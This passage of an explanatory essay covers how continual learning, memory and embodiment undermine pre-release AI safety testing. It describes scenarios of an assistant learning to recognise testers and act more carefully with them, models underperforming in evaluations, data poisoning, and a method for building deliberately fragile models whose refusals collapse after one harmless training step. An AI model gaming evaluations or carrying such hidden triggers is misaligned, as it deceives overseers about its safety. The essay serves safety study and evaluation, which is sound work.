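# Evaluating AI systems that keep learning after release or act through screens, robots and vehicles

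## How deployed AI systems change, and how they act without text

AI evaluation is the testing of what AI systems can do and tend to do, usually before their public release. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests. A typical test checks whether a system will help someone write malicious software, or what share of harmful requests it declines (its refusal rate). The standard methods were developed for large language models that take in text, return text, and stay the same from release until their developer replaces them. A growing number of systems don't fit this pattern. Some keep notes about their users between conversations, a few adjust themselves in response to feedback, and others click through websites, move a robot's joints or steer a car.

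A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further, often on people's ratings of answers, so that it behaves acceptably. After that, the weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), from the news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

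*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) summarizes the usual process in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The last two steps depend on the freeze. For example, a government institute tests a model and writes a report, and the report describes what users get because the same model is then released to them. When the developer wants to improve the model, it trains a new version, and the testers start again.

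A snapshot test examines one fixed copy of a system, and people then use the result to describe the system in use. Snapshot tests can be simple or complex. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) lists single questions with scored answers, long conversations, trials in which the system carries out tasks with tools, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers also test variants of the model, such as copies without the safety training. People who rely on these tests assume that the result holds for every user and for as long as the version is available. Even when a model's weights are fixed, outsiders take some of this on trust because, as Barez notes, companies disclose little about how often they update what they serve.

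### Four levels of learning after release

To describe what happens when the assumption fails, Pacchiardi and colleagues use a small piece of notation. Let *z* be the system's state: everything inside it that affects its next output, including the text in front of it, any saved notes, and the weights. The system draws each output at random from a distribution

*p*(output | *z*, input),

which gives the probability of every possible output for that state and that input. After each exchange an update rule computes a new state from the old one, together with the input, the output and any feedback that came back. In a frozen system the update rule does nothing. The state keeps its release value, and the distribution depends on the input alone. Two users who send the same question may still get different answers, because the draw is random, but they draw from the same distribution.

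Suppose a team of programmers writes dates in an unusual format. One of them asks a coding assistant to add a due date to an invoice form, and corrects it when it uses the wrong format. Whether the assistant repeats the mistake the next time someone sends the same request depends on how it learns from experience.

If the assistant is frozen in the strict sense, it retains nothing from the correction. Even a minute later, it handles the next request with the same *z* and is just as likely to use the wrong format.

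The next level up is learning within a session. Most chat products append each message and reply to a running text, the context window, which the model reads in full before it answers. The programmer's correction is now in that text, so *z* has changed and the right format has become much more likely. When the programmer closes the session, the window empties and the state returns to where it started. But a session can be long. Transformer reports context windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

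With stored memory, an assistant writes a line such as "this team writes dates with the day first" to a file outside its weights and reads the file again in later sessions. Chatbot memory features and saved "skills" work this way, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the context window. The weights are still the ones the testers examined, but the team's assistant now has a different state from another company's assistant, and the difference grows with use.

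At the last level, experience changes the model's weights, which is called online learning when it happens while the system is in use. Each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, a training step slightly adjusts the weights. The date rule is now represented by small changes across many weights, so no file contains it. Whether these changes affect other customers depends on whether the developer keeps a separate copy for each customer or updates one model for everybody. With a shared model, enough corrections from one team could change the dates that other customers get.

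Real systems combine these levels. An assistant with learned weights can also keep notes and a context window. The trajectory of a deployed copy is the series of states and behaviours it passes through over months. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a customer's one-off retraining of a model and the release of a new version from their scheme. Those changes are deliberate, so someone can decide to test them, but an assistant that learns from corrections keeps changing without anyone making a decision.

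### Why changing the weights is hard

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It is a concern for safety testers because, as Barez describes, what a model learns about refusing harmful requests isn't kept separate from everything else in those weights. A coding assistant that keeps learning from its users could stop refusing some harmful requests as well as forget an obsolete library.

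Sources disagree about how serious catastrophic forgetting remains. Transformer calls it as inevitable in modern language models as in the early toy networks, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. The researcher Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (February 2026), argues that larger models forget less because they have more room, so new knowledge interferes less with old. She also lists two remedies that developers already use. One is to mix old training data in with the new. The other, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of extra ones on top, but Chan says it works as a single step and does not accumulate. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), goes furthest and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.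 However, he has just founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and a venture investor's podcast is unlikely to present the opposing case.

### What counts as continual learning

People usually call this subject "continual learning", but they disagree about what the term covers. Barez reserves it for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory features and document retrieval, because somebody can delete a harmful document from an assistant's files, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also uses the term for weight changes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Pacchiardi and colleagues include changes to context, stored memory and weights, because past experience alters present behaviour through each of them.

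The two definitions answer different questions and don't reflect a quarrel between camps. Barez is one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, and Pacchiardi commented on a draft of Barez's essay. Barez's narrower definition separates damage that is easy to undo from damage that is not. The wider definition marks when a snapshot test stops describing the system in use, which happens as soon as anything carries over, whatever the mechanism. The wider definition is more useful for someone who has to decide what a test result covers, and "online learning" is already a good name for the narrower one.

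Whether the problem exists yet also depends on the definition. Continual learning is mostly a matter for the future under the narrow definition, but hundreds of millions of people have been using it for some time under the wide one.

### Acting without text

A system can also depart from the standard pattern by acting, even if it learns nothing. In continuous control, the system outputs quantities on a continuous scale, such as the turning force at a joint or the angle of a steering wheel, and must keep producing them at short intervals until the task ends. Embodiment means that the system has sensors and motors at a particular place in the physical world, where momentum, friction and nearby people affect it.

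A robot arm lifting a cup from a table might be controlled by a network with frozen weights. A hundred times a second, the network receives a camera image and the current joint angles and returns a force for each motor, so a five-second lift takes 500 rounds of input and output. None of those outputs looks like a harmful answer to a question, and the sequence contains no request that the arm might sensibly refuse. Whether a command is dangerous depends on where and when the arm carries it out, since the force that swings it through empty air could break a wrist in its path. A one-second stall only delays a chatbot's answer, but it makes the arm miss 100 commands while the cup falls.

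The arm's state *z* never changes, so its output distribution depends only on the input, exactly as in a frozen chatbot. But each input depends on the arm's earlier outputs. If the gripper nudges the cup to the left, the next image shows the cup further left, and after a few such nudges the camera may show a scene that no tester ever recorded. Even knowing how the arm responds to every image in a collection doesn't tell us which images its actions will lead to. Evaluators therefore distinguish open-loop tests, which score outputs on recorded inputs, from closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it sees next. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the same feedback in systems that learn, for example when a user reacts to the last answer or the system picks its own next input by choosing which tool to call. In those systems, the feedback changes the state as well as the inputs.

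Agents that operate a computer through its screen fall between chatbots and robot arms. Their clicks and keystrokes are discrete, and most web pages will wait for them, but actions such as placing an order have real consequences. Patel finds it odd that AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code, since it is easy to check whether, for example, an item was ordered. Much of his explanation is that computer-use tasks are harder to repeat. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task, each on an identical copy of the code, but if a thousand agents went through the same Amazon checkout, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular sites for agents to practise on, but so far this takes a great deal of manual work. Testers face the same difficulty when they want to repeat a trial under identical conditions, and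 it is worse with physical robots.

### What is in use and what is still research

Learning within a session and learning through stored memory are ordinary product features. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay of August 2026, describes continual learning at the time as "entirely explicit", meaning that software assembles large collections of text files and inserts them into the context when it computes that the moment is right. The results can be clumsy. For example, a chatbot may end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. Among physical systems, factories have used robot arms that repeat a programmed path for decades, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities.

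Companies still release the leading general-purpose models as numbered versions, as one would expect if they train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (19 November 2026) lists that month's new models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Some narrower products do update a model's weights based on use. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept, and Inc. Russia reports that a start-up called Trajectory sells automatic retraining of openly available models on customers' feedback.

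In research, some models change their own weights. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model, and the small network changes its own weights when it receives surprising input. In November 2026, a group from six American universities posted a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, 3,000 practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace without training tools, and could test an edit up to 20 times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but five of the eight reported sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Nobody had replicated the work, and each session began again from the original weights, so improvements did not accumulate.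 Another result in the same article may matter more to testers, because it shows that changing very few weights can have a large effect. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, and that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a rumour in August 2026 that Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, might have a model that updates its weights while it reads a document. The article relies on an investor's remark about a coming launch, a supposed tester from an anonymous company and unnamed experts, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new laboratories founded in two years, which have raised $23 billion between them.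 Fewer than 35% of them have commercial products.

### When learning might reach the weights

Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 about when continual learning will be solved differ widely. Transformer reports that in mid-2025 Patel called its absence a huge problem that would take more than the next few years to solve, and that Sutskever later agreed with him on Patel's podcast. In August 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution and faster progress in robotics. In January 2026, Barez still thought continual learning at scale in the leading models was "pretty far by AI timelines".

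By June 2026 Patel, who had been among the doubters, was sketching what learning after release might look like at the end of 2027. His argument starts from how much memory a context window uses. For one well-known open model, each token in the context window takes up about 35 million times as much memory as the weights retain per token of training. Lessons from months of work would therefore have to go back into the weights. But the standard training step needs far more data than one customer's sessions supply, which is why products like Cursor Tab learn a single set of lessons from millions of users.

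Patel considers on-policy self-distillation the most promising solution. A copy of the model that still has a long working session in its context serves as the teacher. A copy without that context attempts the task, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. No outside judge has to score the result, and the update stays small, which should limit forgetting. Patel imagines an AI that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the AI learned that week. Most improvement would then happen after release, so tests done before release would miss it.

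As of late November 2026, Douglas's forecast had not visibly come true for weights. However, "satisfying" is open to interpretation, and anyone who counts stored memory as continual learning could say he was partly right. Others doubt that the weights need to change at all. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that simply scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation as a substitute for weight updates. If that view proves correct, evaluators will keep receiving models with fixed weights, but the state *z* will still change, in files and context windows that differ between users.

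## Deciding what a test of a fixed copy can establish

Suppose a government institute sends 1,000 harmful requests to a coding assistant, and the assistant declines 990 of them. The institute has learned only how one copy answered those 1,000 requests, but people will read its report as a claim about how the assistant will treat its users over the coming months. Drawing that conclusion from the test requires assuming that the system in use is the same as the one tested, that it receives similar inputs, and that the test shows the consequences that matter.

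The premises can be written as a formula. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of interactions in which input *x* comes up, and *h*(*x*, *y*) the harm that follows when the system answers *x* with *y*. As before, *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) is the probability of output *y* when the system is in state *z*. The average harm per interaction is

*H* = Σₓ *D*(*x*) Σᵧ *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) *h*(*x*, *y*).

Nobody can measure *H* before release. The institute instead measures a sum of the same form, replacing *z* with the state of the copy it received, *D* with its own list of requests, and *h* with a grader's score. Each premise justifies one of these replacements, and a single bad replacement can make the result a poor estimate of *H*.

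Even with a frozen chatbot, it is hard to guarantee that the inputs in use will be similar to those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between results before release and performance in the real world, and gives the example that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around safety training. Suppose the assistant declines 99% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 60% of those in the past tense, and a quarter of the harmful requests in use are in the past tense. The true refusal rate is then about 89%. If the institute tests only plain wording, it will report a rate ten points too high, even though the assistant hasn't changed since the test.

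### How memory, learning and action break the inference

Once an assistant has stored memories, it is no longer the same system as the fresh copy that was tested. For example, an assistant at a security firm might have saved the note "this team has permission to attack its clients' servers". With that note in its context, it may help with something that the fresh copy declined. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing the configuration that people actually use, because memory defaults, system instructions and access to information can all change what a fixed model does across sessions. A developer therefore can't establish that two systems are the same just by showing that their weights are identical.

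Weight updates break the same premise and are harder to undo than a saved note, because going back to an earlier copy discards everything useful the system has learned since. But how long a system keeps what it learns matters more here than where it stores it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that adapt during use, treats the two as independent, since an external memory can persist without any training and a weight update can be temporary. A robot that adjusts its weights during a packing job and resets them afterwards starts every job as the system that the testers saw, while a chatbot with fixed weights and a permanent memory starts each conversation with whatever it has saved since the test.

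A snapshot test can mislead even when a robot arm has frozen weights and no memory, and so fully satisfies the sameness premise. The arm's movements affect what its camera sees next, so *D* depends on the arm's own behaviour and a list of recorded images can't stand in for it. The grader's score is also a poor substitute for *h*, because it can measure how closely the arm's commands match an expert's but not whether someone's hand would have been in the way.

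In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) show that this affects real verdicts. They used driving logs to update software that plans a car's path, then tested the same saved versions in open loop and in closed loop. Agreeing on which copy was under test didn't settle whether an update had made it worse, because the verdict could depend on the kind of test and on the measure. Over 12 runs of one planner, the closed-loop score fell after the updates and stayed down, yet backward transfer, a common measure of forgetting, showed no detectable change.

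### Barez's argument that evaluations expire

Barez addresses the first of these problems, that the system in use is no longer the one tested. He argues that testing before release works because the institute tests the same model, *M*, that the developer releases. If the model learns from its users, they are soon using *M*′, then *M*″, and the report describes neither, so the evaluation has what he calls "a half-life".

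He imagines a coding assistant six months after release. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, so it has learned more about exploiting them since the institute measured its abilities. Other users, many of them professionals with a good reason to ask, have objected to its refusals. A system that learns from user satisfaction could learn to give way when someone objects. Both changes can happen without an attacker, though *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could also poison the data a model learns from.

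Barez also imagines that the assistant learns to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions, and becomes more careful with them than with ordinary users. Testing again doesn't help in this case, because the new result would be as misleading as the old one. The problem doesn't require learning after release either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere.

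Barez is right that a release test can't guarantee anything about a system that has since changed, but offers scenarios rather than measurements. A change in the weights needn't change behaviour in a way that matters. A model could update every hour for a month and still decline exactly the same requests. How much safety a system loses through ordinary learning has to be measured, and the results of experiments on memory and on weight updates differ between systems.

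"Half-life" is also a slightly unfortunate metaphor. Radioactive atoms decay at a fixed rate whatever anyone does to them, so one can measure the rate once and plan around it. But how long a test result stays valid depends on what the system experiences. The result might still hold after a year of invoice forms and then become invalid after one afternoon of unusual corrections, and an expiry date printed on the report would be wrong in both cases.

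### The case for pausing, copying and testing

One reply to Barez is that a digital system has a definite state at every moment, however much it learns. Its developer can switch off learning, save the state, copy it to another machine and run every test that the institute ran before release. The old methods still apply because the copy is frozen. If Monday's result is out of date by Friday, the developer can test a new copy. On this view, learning changes how often people need to test, but not the methods they use.

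Even critics of snapshot testing rely on it. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluation to centre on trajectories, but their proposed test environment would suspend a system's learning at regular intervals and run ordinary benchmarks and red-teaming on it, producing a trajectory made up of snapshot results.

Copying also permits experiments that would be impossible with a human employee. A tester can copy the software of a robot that has adapted to a kitchen, restore the old weights in the copy while keeping everything else, and run both versions on the same task. *In-Context Learning for Robots* notes that this comparison isolates what the weight updates contributed.

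*LiSA* (2026) gives a small example of routine pausing. It tests a guardrail, a filter that allows or refuses requests. At the end of each simulated day, the guardrail received the correct labels for cases it had got wrong and updated its memory. The experimenters then scored it on a fixed set of cases never used for learning.

Barez and Chan both fear that a system under continual testing will learn to pass the tests. Testing a copy with learning switched off, then deleting the copy, partly addresses this because the system in use can't learn from a test it was never given. But a developer who sees the scores and keeps only the updates that score well can still fit the system to the test, even if the system in use is never given the questions.

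*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents what is probably the strongest formal version of the defence. It covers systems that analyse data and make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance to the body as the original does. The aim is to keep the rate of false positives, where the system wrongly answers yes, at or below 5%. A single change to a system can greatly affect this rate. The paper cites an agent whose false-positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

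Their procedure freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer is no. It counts the false yeses and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate, a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance. The new version replaces the old one only if this bound is at most about 4.5% in every simulated scenario.

Fresh data matter because a version could memorize the right decision for every stored test case and answer yes to everything else. It would get a perfect score on a fixed benchmark but be wrong on every new study where the answer is no. Even with fresh data, repeated testing can let a bad version through by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

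Sun and colleagues therefore give the system a lifetime allowance for this kind of mistake, 0.5% in their examples, and divide it among the updates. They reserve part of it for uncertainty about the reference analysis, then give update number *r* a share of the rest proportional to 1/*r*². The first update gets about 61% of the rest, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges, the total never exceeds the allowance. They prove that the probability of *ever* deploying a version above the error limit in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%, no matter how many updates anyone proposes or how they choose them.

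They tested the method on the drug analyst and on another that decides whether to launch a shopping app feature. Validation lowered the peak error rate from 9.8% to at most 4.5% for the first and from 18.3% to at most 4.4% for the second. The systems kept 82% and 96%, respectively, of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. The number of simulated studies needed grows only with the logarithm of the update number.

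So the method still works for at least some systems that keep learning, including systems that change without limit. But the guarantee requires an endless supply of new cases with known answers, and it covers only the scenarios that the developer simulates. A statistician can write down what a drug study looks like when two products differ, but nobody can write down every harmful thing that a person might ask of a coding assistant. The drug and shopping analysts also took little computation to check, because fixed code computed their decisions and the validator could skip most calls to the language model. Each version also has to stay fixed until the next check, so a passing result no longer applies once an analyst has taken new notes.

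### Where pausing and copying runs out

Update frequency matters for testing when every user has a different copy. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) puts Cursor Tab's update cycle at 1.5 to 2 hours, or 12 to 16 versions a day. Because everyone shares one model, automated tests could plausibly keep up, but a red team that needs two weeks could not. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would be 720,000 versions a day. She also imagines that half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

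Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after every step would be ideal, but reject it because a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user has too many tasks and too many copies to test. The approach worked in older research on online learning, where one system learned a list of well-defined tasks. Robots add to the difficulty. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, calls exhaustive retesting impractical because the range of inputs is so large and the outputs are random.

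A developer could test a system only before release and try to reproduce the conditions it will meet later. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that this will work for systems with months of memories. A developer can fabricate a memory of the right size, but fabricating the chains of cause and effect in a real one is much harder. Copies made during use avoid this problem because their memories are real, but the essay expects regular tests of these copies to take a lot of resources. It is cautiously optimistic about tests without realistic memories if the system learns in readable text and can't move too far from the tested version.

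For physical systems, the defence is also incomplete, and a larger budget would not fix it. A tester who pauses a robot arm halfway through a lift and copies its state gets the same network and memory, but the copy does not include the cup, the table or the person standing nearby. Copying therefore restores the premise that the system is the same, but not the other two premises.

Most developers who allow learning will therefore test at intervals and let some updates through between tests. They then rely on each result to cover updates made after the test. To what extent does the result still apply after those updates?

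### What identical answers can hide

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, prove that a model's answers before an update can't settle the matter. Their definitions are narrow, which makes the result easier to state. Let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs, each made of an input and an output, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that supplies them. A model *f* with weights θ is statically *O*-aligned if

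*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*.

In other words, it never gives a forbidden answer. A black-box test, which sees only inputs and outputs, can check this directly by asking.

Now let *V* be a set of training examples and let *L* be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on them. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α ∇*L*(θ; *V*),

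where ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and α is the step size. The model is *V*-robust *O*-aligned if it still gives no forbidden answer after this one step, for every α ≥ 0. This is a strict definition because it includes absurdly large steps, but the proof doesn't depend on that: it works for any fixed positive step size.

The theorem holds for any non-empty *O* and *V*, subject to some mild conditions. It states that static alignment doesn't imply robustness to the update, and that no black-box test can certify such robustness, even with unlimited questions.

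The proof constructs two models that give identical answers and learn differently. It takes the last layer of a network, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and splits it into two layers, *W*₁ followed by *W*₂. It then inserts an invertible matrix *A* and its inverse between them:

*W*₂*W*₁*x* = *W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁*x*.

Because *A*⁻¹ cancels *A*, the new model, with layers *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹, gives the same output as the original for every input, so no question can distinguish them. But each layer's training step depends on the other layer's weights, so the choice of *A* affects how the model changes when it learns. Bakman and colleagues show that one can choose *A* so that a single training step on *V* makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer.

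The smallest case has one number in each layer. Let *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*, with a single training example, *x* = 1, whose target is 1.1. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. One model has weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) = (1, 1). The other has (10, 0.1), which is the same model with *A* = 10 inserted. Both output 1, so the error is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

The gradient for each weight is the error times the *other* weight, so the step adds 0.01 times the other weight. In the first model, both weights go from 1 to 1.01, and the new output is 1.01 × 1.01 ≈ 1.02. In the second, *w*₁ goes from 10 to 10.001 and *w*₂ from 0.1 to 0.2, so the new output is about 2.00. The same training example moved the first model's output a fifth of the way to the target and the second's far past it.

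In general, the output after the step in this example is

1 + 0.01(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) + 0.0001.

A tester who asks questions learns only the product of the weights, *w*₁*w*₂. The update depends on the sum of their squares, which can take any value from 2 upwards while the product stays at 1. With a step a hundred times smaller, the weights (100, 0.01) also have a product of about 2 after the update, so reducing the step size doesn't remove the problem.

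With one number per layer, *A* can only exaggerate what the model learns from training. If there are at least two units between the layers, it can also redirect what the model learns, so that training on a mathematics problem changes the answer to an unrelated request. The conditions exclude cases where this is impossible, such as a model that makes no error on the training examples, for which the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way may grow in proportion to the number of units between the layers.

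This proves that such models exist. The proof covers one step, squared error, and updates to the final two layers only, though the paper argues that it extends to other loss functions. It doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces the bad twin.

### Fragile models built on purpose

To test whether real language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues trained some to do so. They started from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, two openly available models with about 3 and 7 billion weights, and used a training objective with two terms. The first rewarded safe answers with the current weights. For the second, they computed the weights that one ordinary update would produce and rewarded *harmful* answers with those. The jailbreak experiment used about 1,000 examples of each kind, and the update used 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.

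They then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that they hadn't used in training. A separate model classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe answers before the update and after a single training step on different harmless datasets. Dolly is another collection of general instructions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Before | After the same Alpaca examples | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
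|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Fragile Llama | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Fragile Mistral | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

The fragile Llama's score fell from 0.954 to 0.085 after one harmless update step, while the ordinary Llama's went from 0.975 to 0.973. The Mistral results are more worrying in one respect, because the fragile model scored higher than the ordinary one before the update. A customer who chose between them on this test would have picked the dangerous model.

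Other behaviour could be hidden in the same way. In a separate experiment, fragile versions of both models revealed none of the private facts they were supposed to have forgotten, but revealed all of them after one Alpaca step. Further harmless training did not repair the damage. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama's AdvBench score was still only 0.185.

The attack transferred only weakly to GSM8K in the main experiment, as the last column shows. A step on mathematics problems left the fragile Llama at 0.923, close to where it started. The appendix reports a much larger effect for a Llama built for steps ten times as large. A GSM8K step of that size raised its average harmfulness on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85, as rated by a different judge on a scale from 1 to 5. The attacker may therefore not always need to guess roughly what data the model will learn from.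 With steps ten times smaller than in the main experiment, the attack failed. The fragile models gave many unsafe answers even before the update, and the update hardly changed them.

Bakman and colleagues built these models deliberately and don't claim that hair-trigger behaviour commonly emerges in standard training. The ordinary Llama's scores are some evidence that it doesn't, at least for a single step. They concede that their fragile language models, unlike the pair in the proof, don't give exactly the same answers as the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test might find a difference. They reply that an attacker who knows the benchmark can add its questions to the safe training examples. This is convincing for public benchmarks but less so for questions that the testers keep secret.

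How much an evaluator should worry about this kind of trap depends on who supplied the model. If the developer trained it normally and has no reason to plant a trap, gradual erosion over many updates is the more likely danger. A trap is a more serious concern for a company that downloads a model from a stranger and lets it learn from customers. A few thousand training examples were enough to build the trap, and the resulting model would have passed the usual safety tests.

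### What a tester can still claim

The theorem shows that a model's answers before an update cannot establish that it will stay safe afterwards, no matter how many questions are asked or how good they are. It does not refute the strictest form of the pause-and-copy defence, in which a developer tests every updated version before anyone uses it. That developer needs only static alignment, which questions can check. The theorem does apply to a developer who lets updates go live before testing them, or who asks a regulator to approve future learning based on the model's current answers.

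Trying updates in advance can also still be useful despite the theorem. A tester can copy the system, train the copy on data like those expected in use, and question it again. This is not a static test, because the answers depend on how the model learns. One trial step on Alpaca or Dolly would have exposed the fragile Llama, but a tester who tried only GSM8K at the original step size would have seen 0.923 and approved it.

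Trial updates therefore provide evidence about the updates the tester tried. To extend the result to other updates, the tester needs a reason to think they will have similar effects, and the GSM8K results show that both the data and the step size can matter. The updated copy is another set of weights that the tester knows through its answers, so the same theorem applies to whatever the copy learns next.

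Looking inside the model might eventually do better than testing its answers, because the twins in the proof have different weights even though they give all the same answers. In the two-number example, (10, 0.1) is obviously lopsided, but with 3 billion weights it is much less clear what to look for. Barez favours checking whether the mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, but says that mature methods for following them through learning don't yet exist.

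## Testing a system that keeps a memory

The theorem about weight updates doesn't apply to a system that learns only by saving text. Such a system stores what it learns in files that a tester can read, copy, empty or replace. The tester can therefore give the same model the same test with different memories and compare the results.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, the system instructions and the surrounding software, and leave the weights alone.
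2. Run a safety test with the memory empty.
3. Give the system ordinary, harmless work that doesn't overlap with the test, and let it save whatever it normally saves.
4. At regular intervals, switch off saving, run the identical test again, then switch saving back on and continue the work.
5. Replace the memory with other text of the same length and run the test once more.

Saving is off during each test so that the agent can't learn from it. The equal-length text is a control, since a longer prompt can change a model's answers whatever its content. Let *R*(*m*) be the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the system carries out, when text *m* is in its context. For a memory *M* and a control text *C*,

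*R*(*M*) − *R*(∅) = [*R*(*M*) − *R*(*C*)] + [*R*(*C*) − *R*(∅)].

The difference between *M* and *C* measures the effect of the notes' content, and the difference between *C* and the empty memory measures the effect of the extra text.

### Notes from harmless work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest example in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They tested seven models as agents that browse the web or plan chores in a simulated home. After each task, software summarizes what the agent did and how it turned out in a short note. For each new request, the software finds the three most relevant notes and gives them to the model along with the request. In the main experiments, every note came from a harmless task.

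In the offline setting, a system called Agent Workflow Memory built the memory by extracting reusable procedures from a fixed set of tasks, then added nothing more. In the online setting, a system called ReasoningBank kept adding notes to the memory while the agent worked.

The offline web agents drew their notes from 812 tasks on WebArena, a collection of working websites such as shops and forums, and the household agents drew theirs from 269 chores. Zhao and colleagues then measured the web agents' harmful compliance on 100 harmful browser tasks from BrowserART and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. For the household agents, they used 269 dangerous instructions from SafeAgentBench, such as pouring water over an alarm clock and switching it on. The table gives the rates in percent, first without memory and then with the offline memory.

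| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
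| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates rose, by between 1.8 and 14 points. Some of these rises are weak evidence on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise on BrowserART, for example, amounts to six more tasks out of 100. But if memory had no effect, each rate would have been about as likely to fall as to rise, so 21 rises would be very unlikely, even allowing for the models sharing the same tasks.

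In the online setting, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test after every 10 web tasks or 20 chores. Harmful compliance rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. They also ran the equal-length control on five of the models, replacing the notes with extra system instructions.

| Model | BrowserART: no memory | Notes | Equal-length text | SafeAgentBench: no memory | Notes | Equal-length text |
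|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
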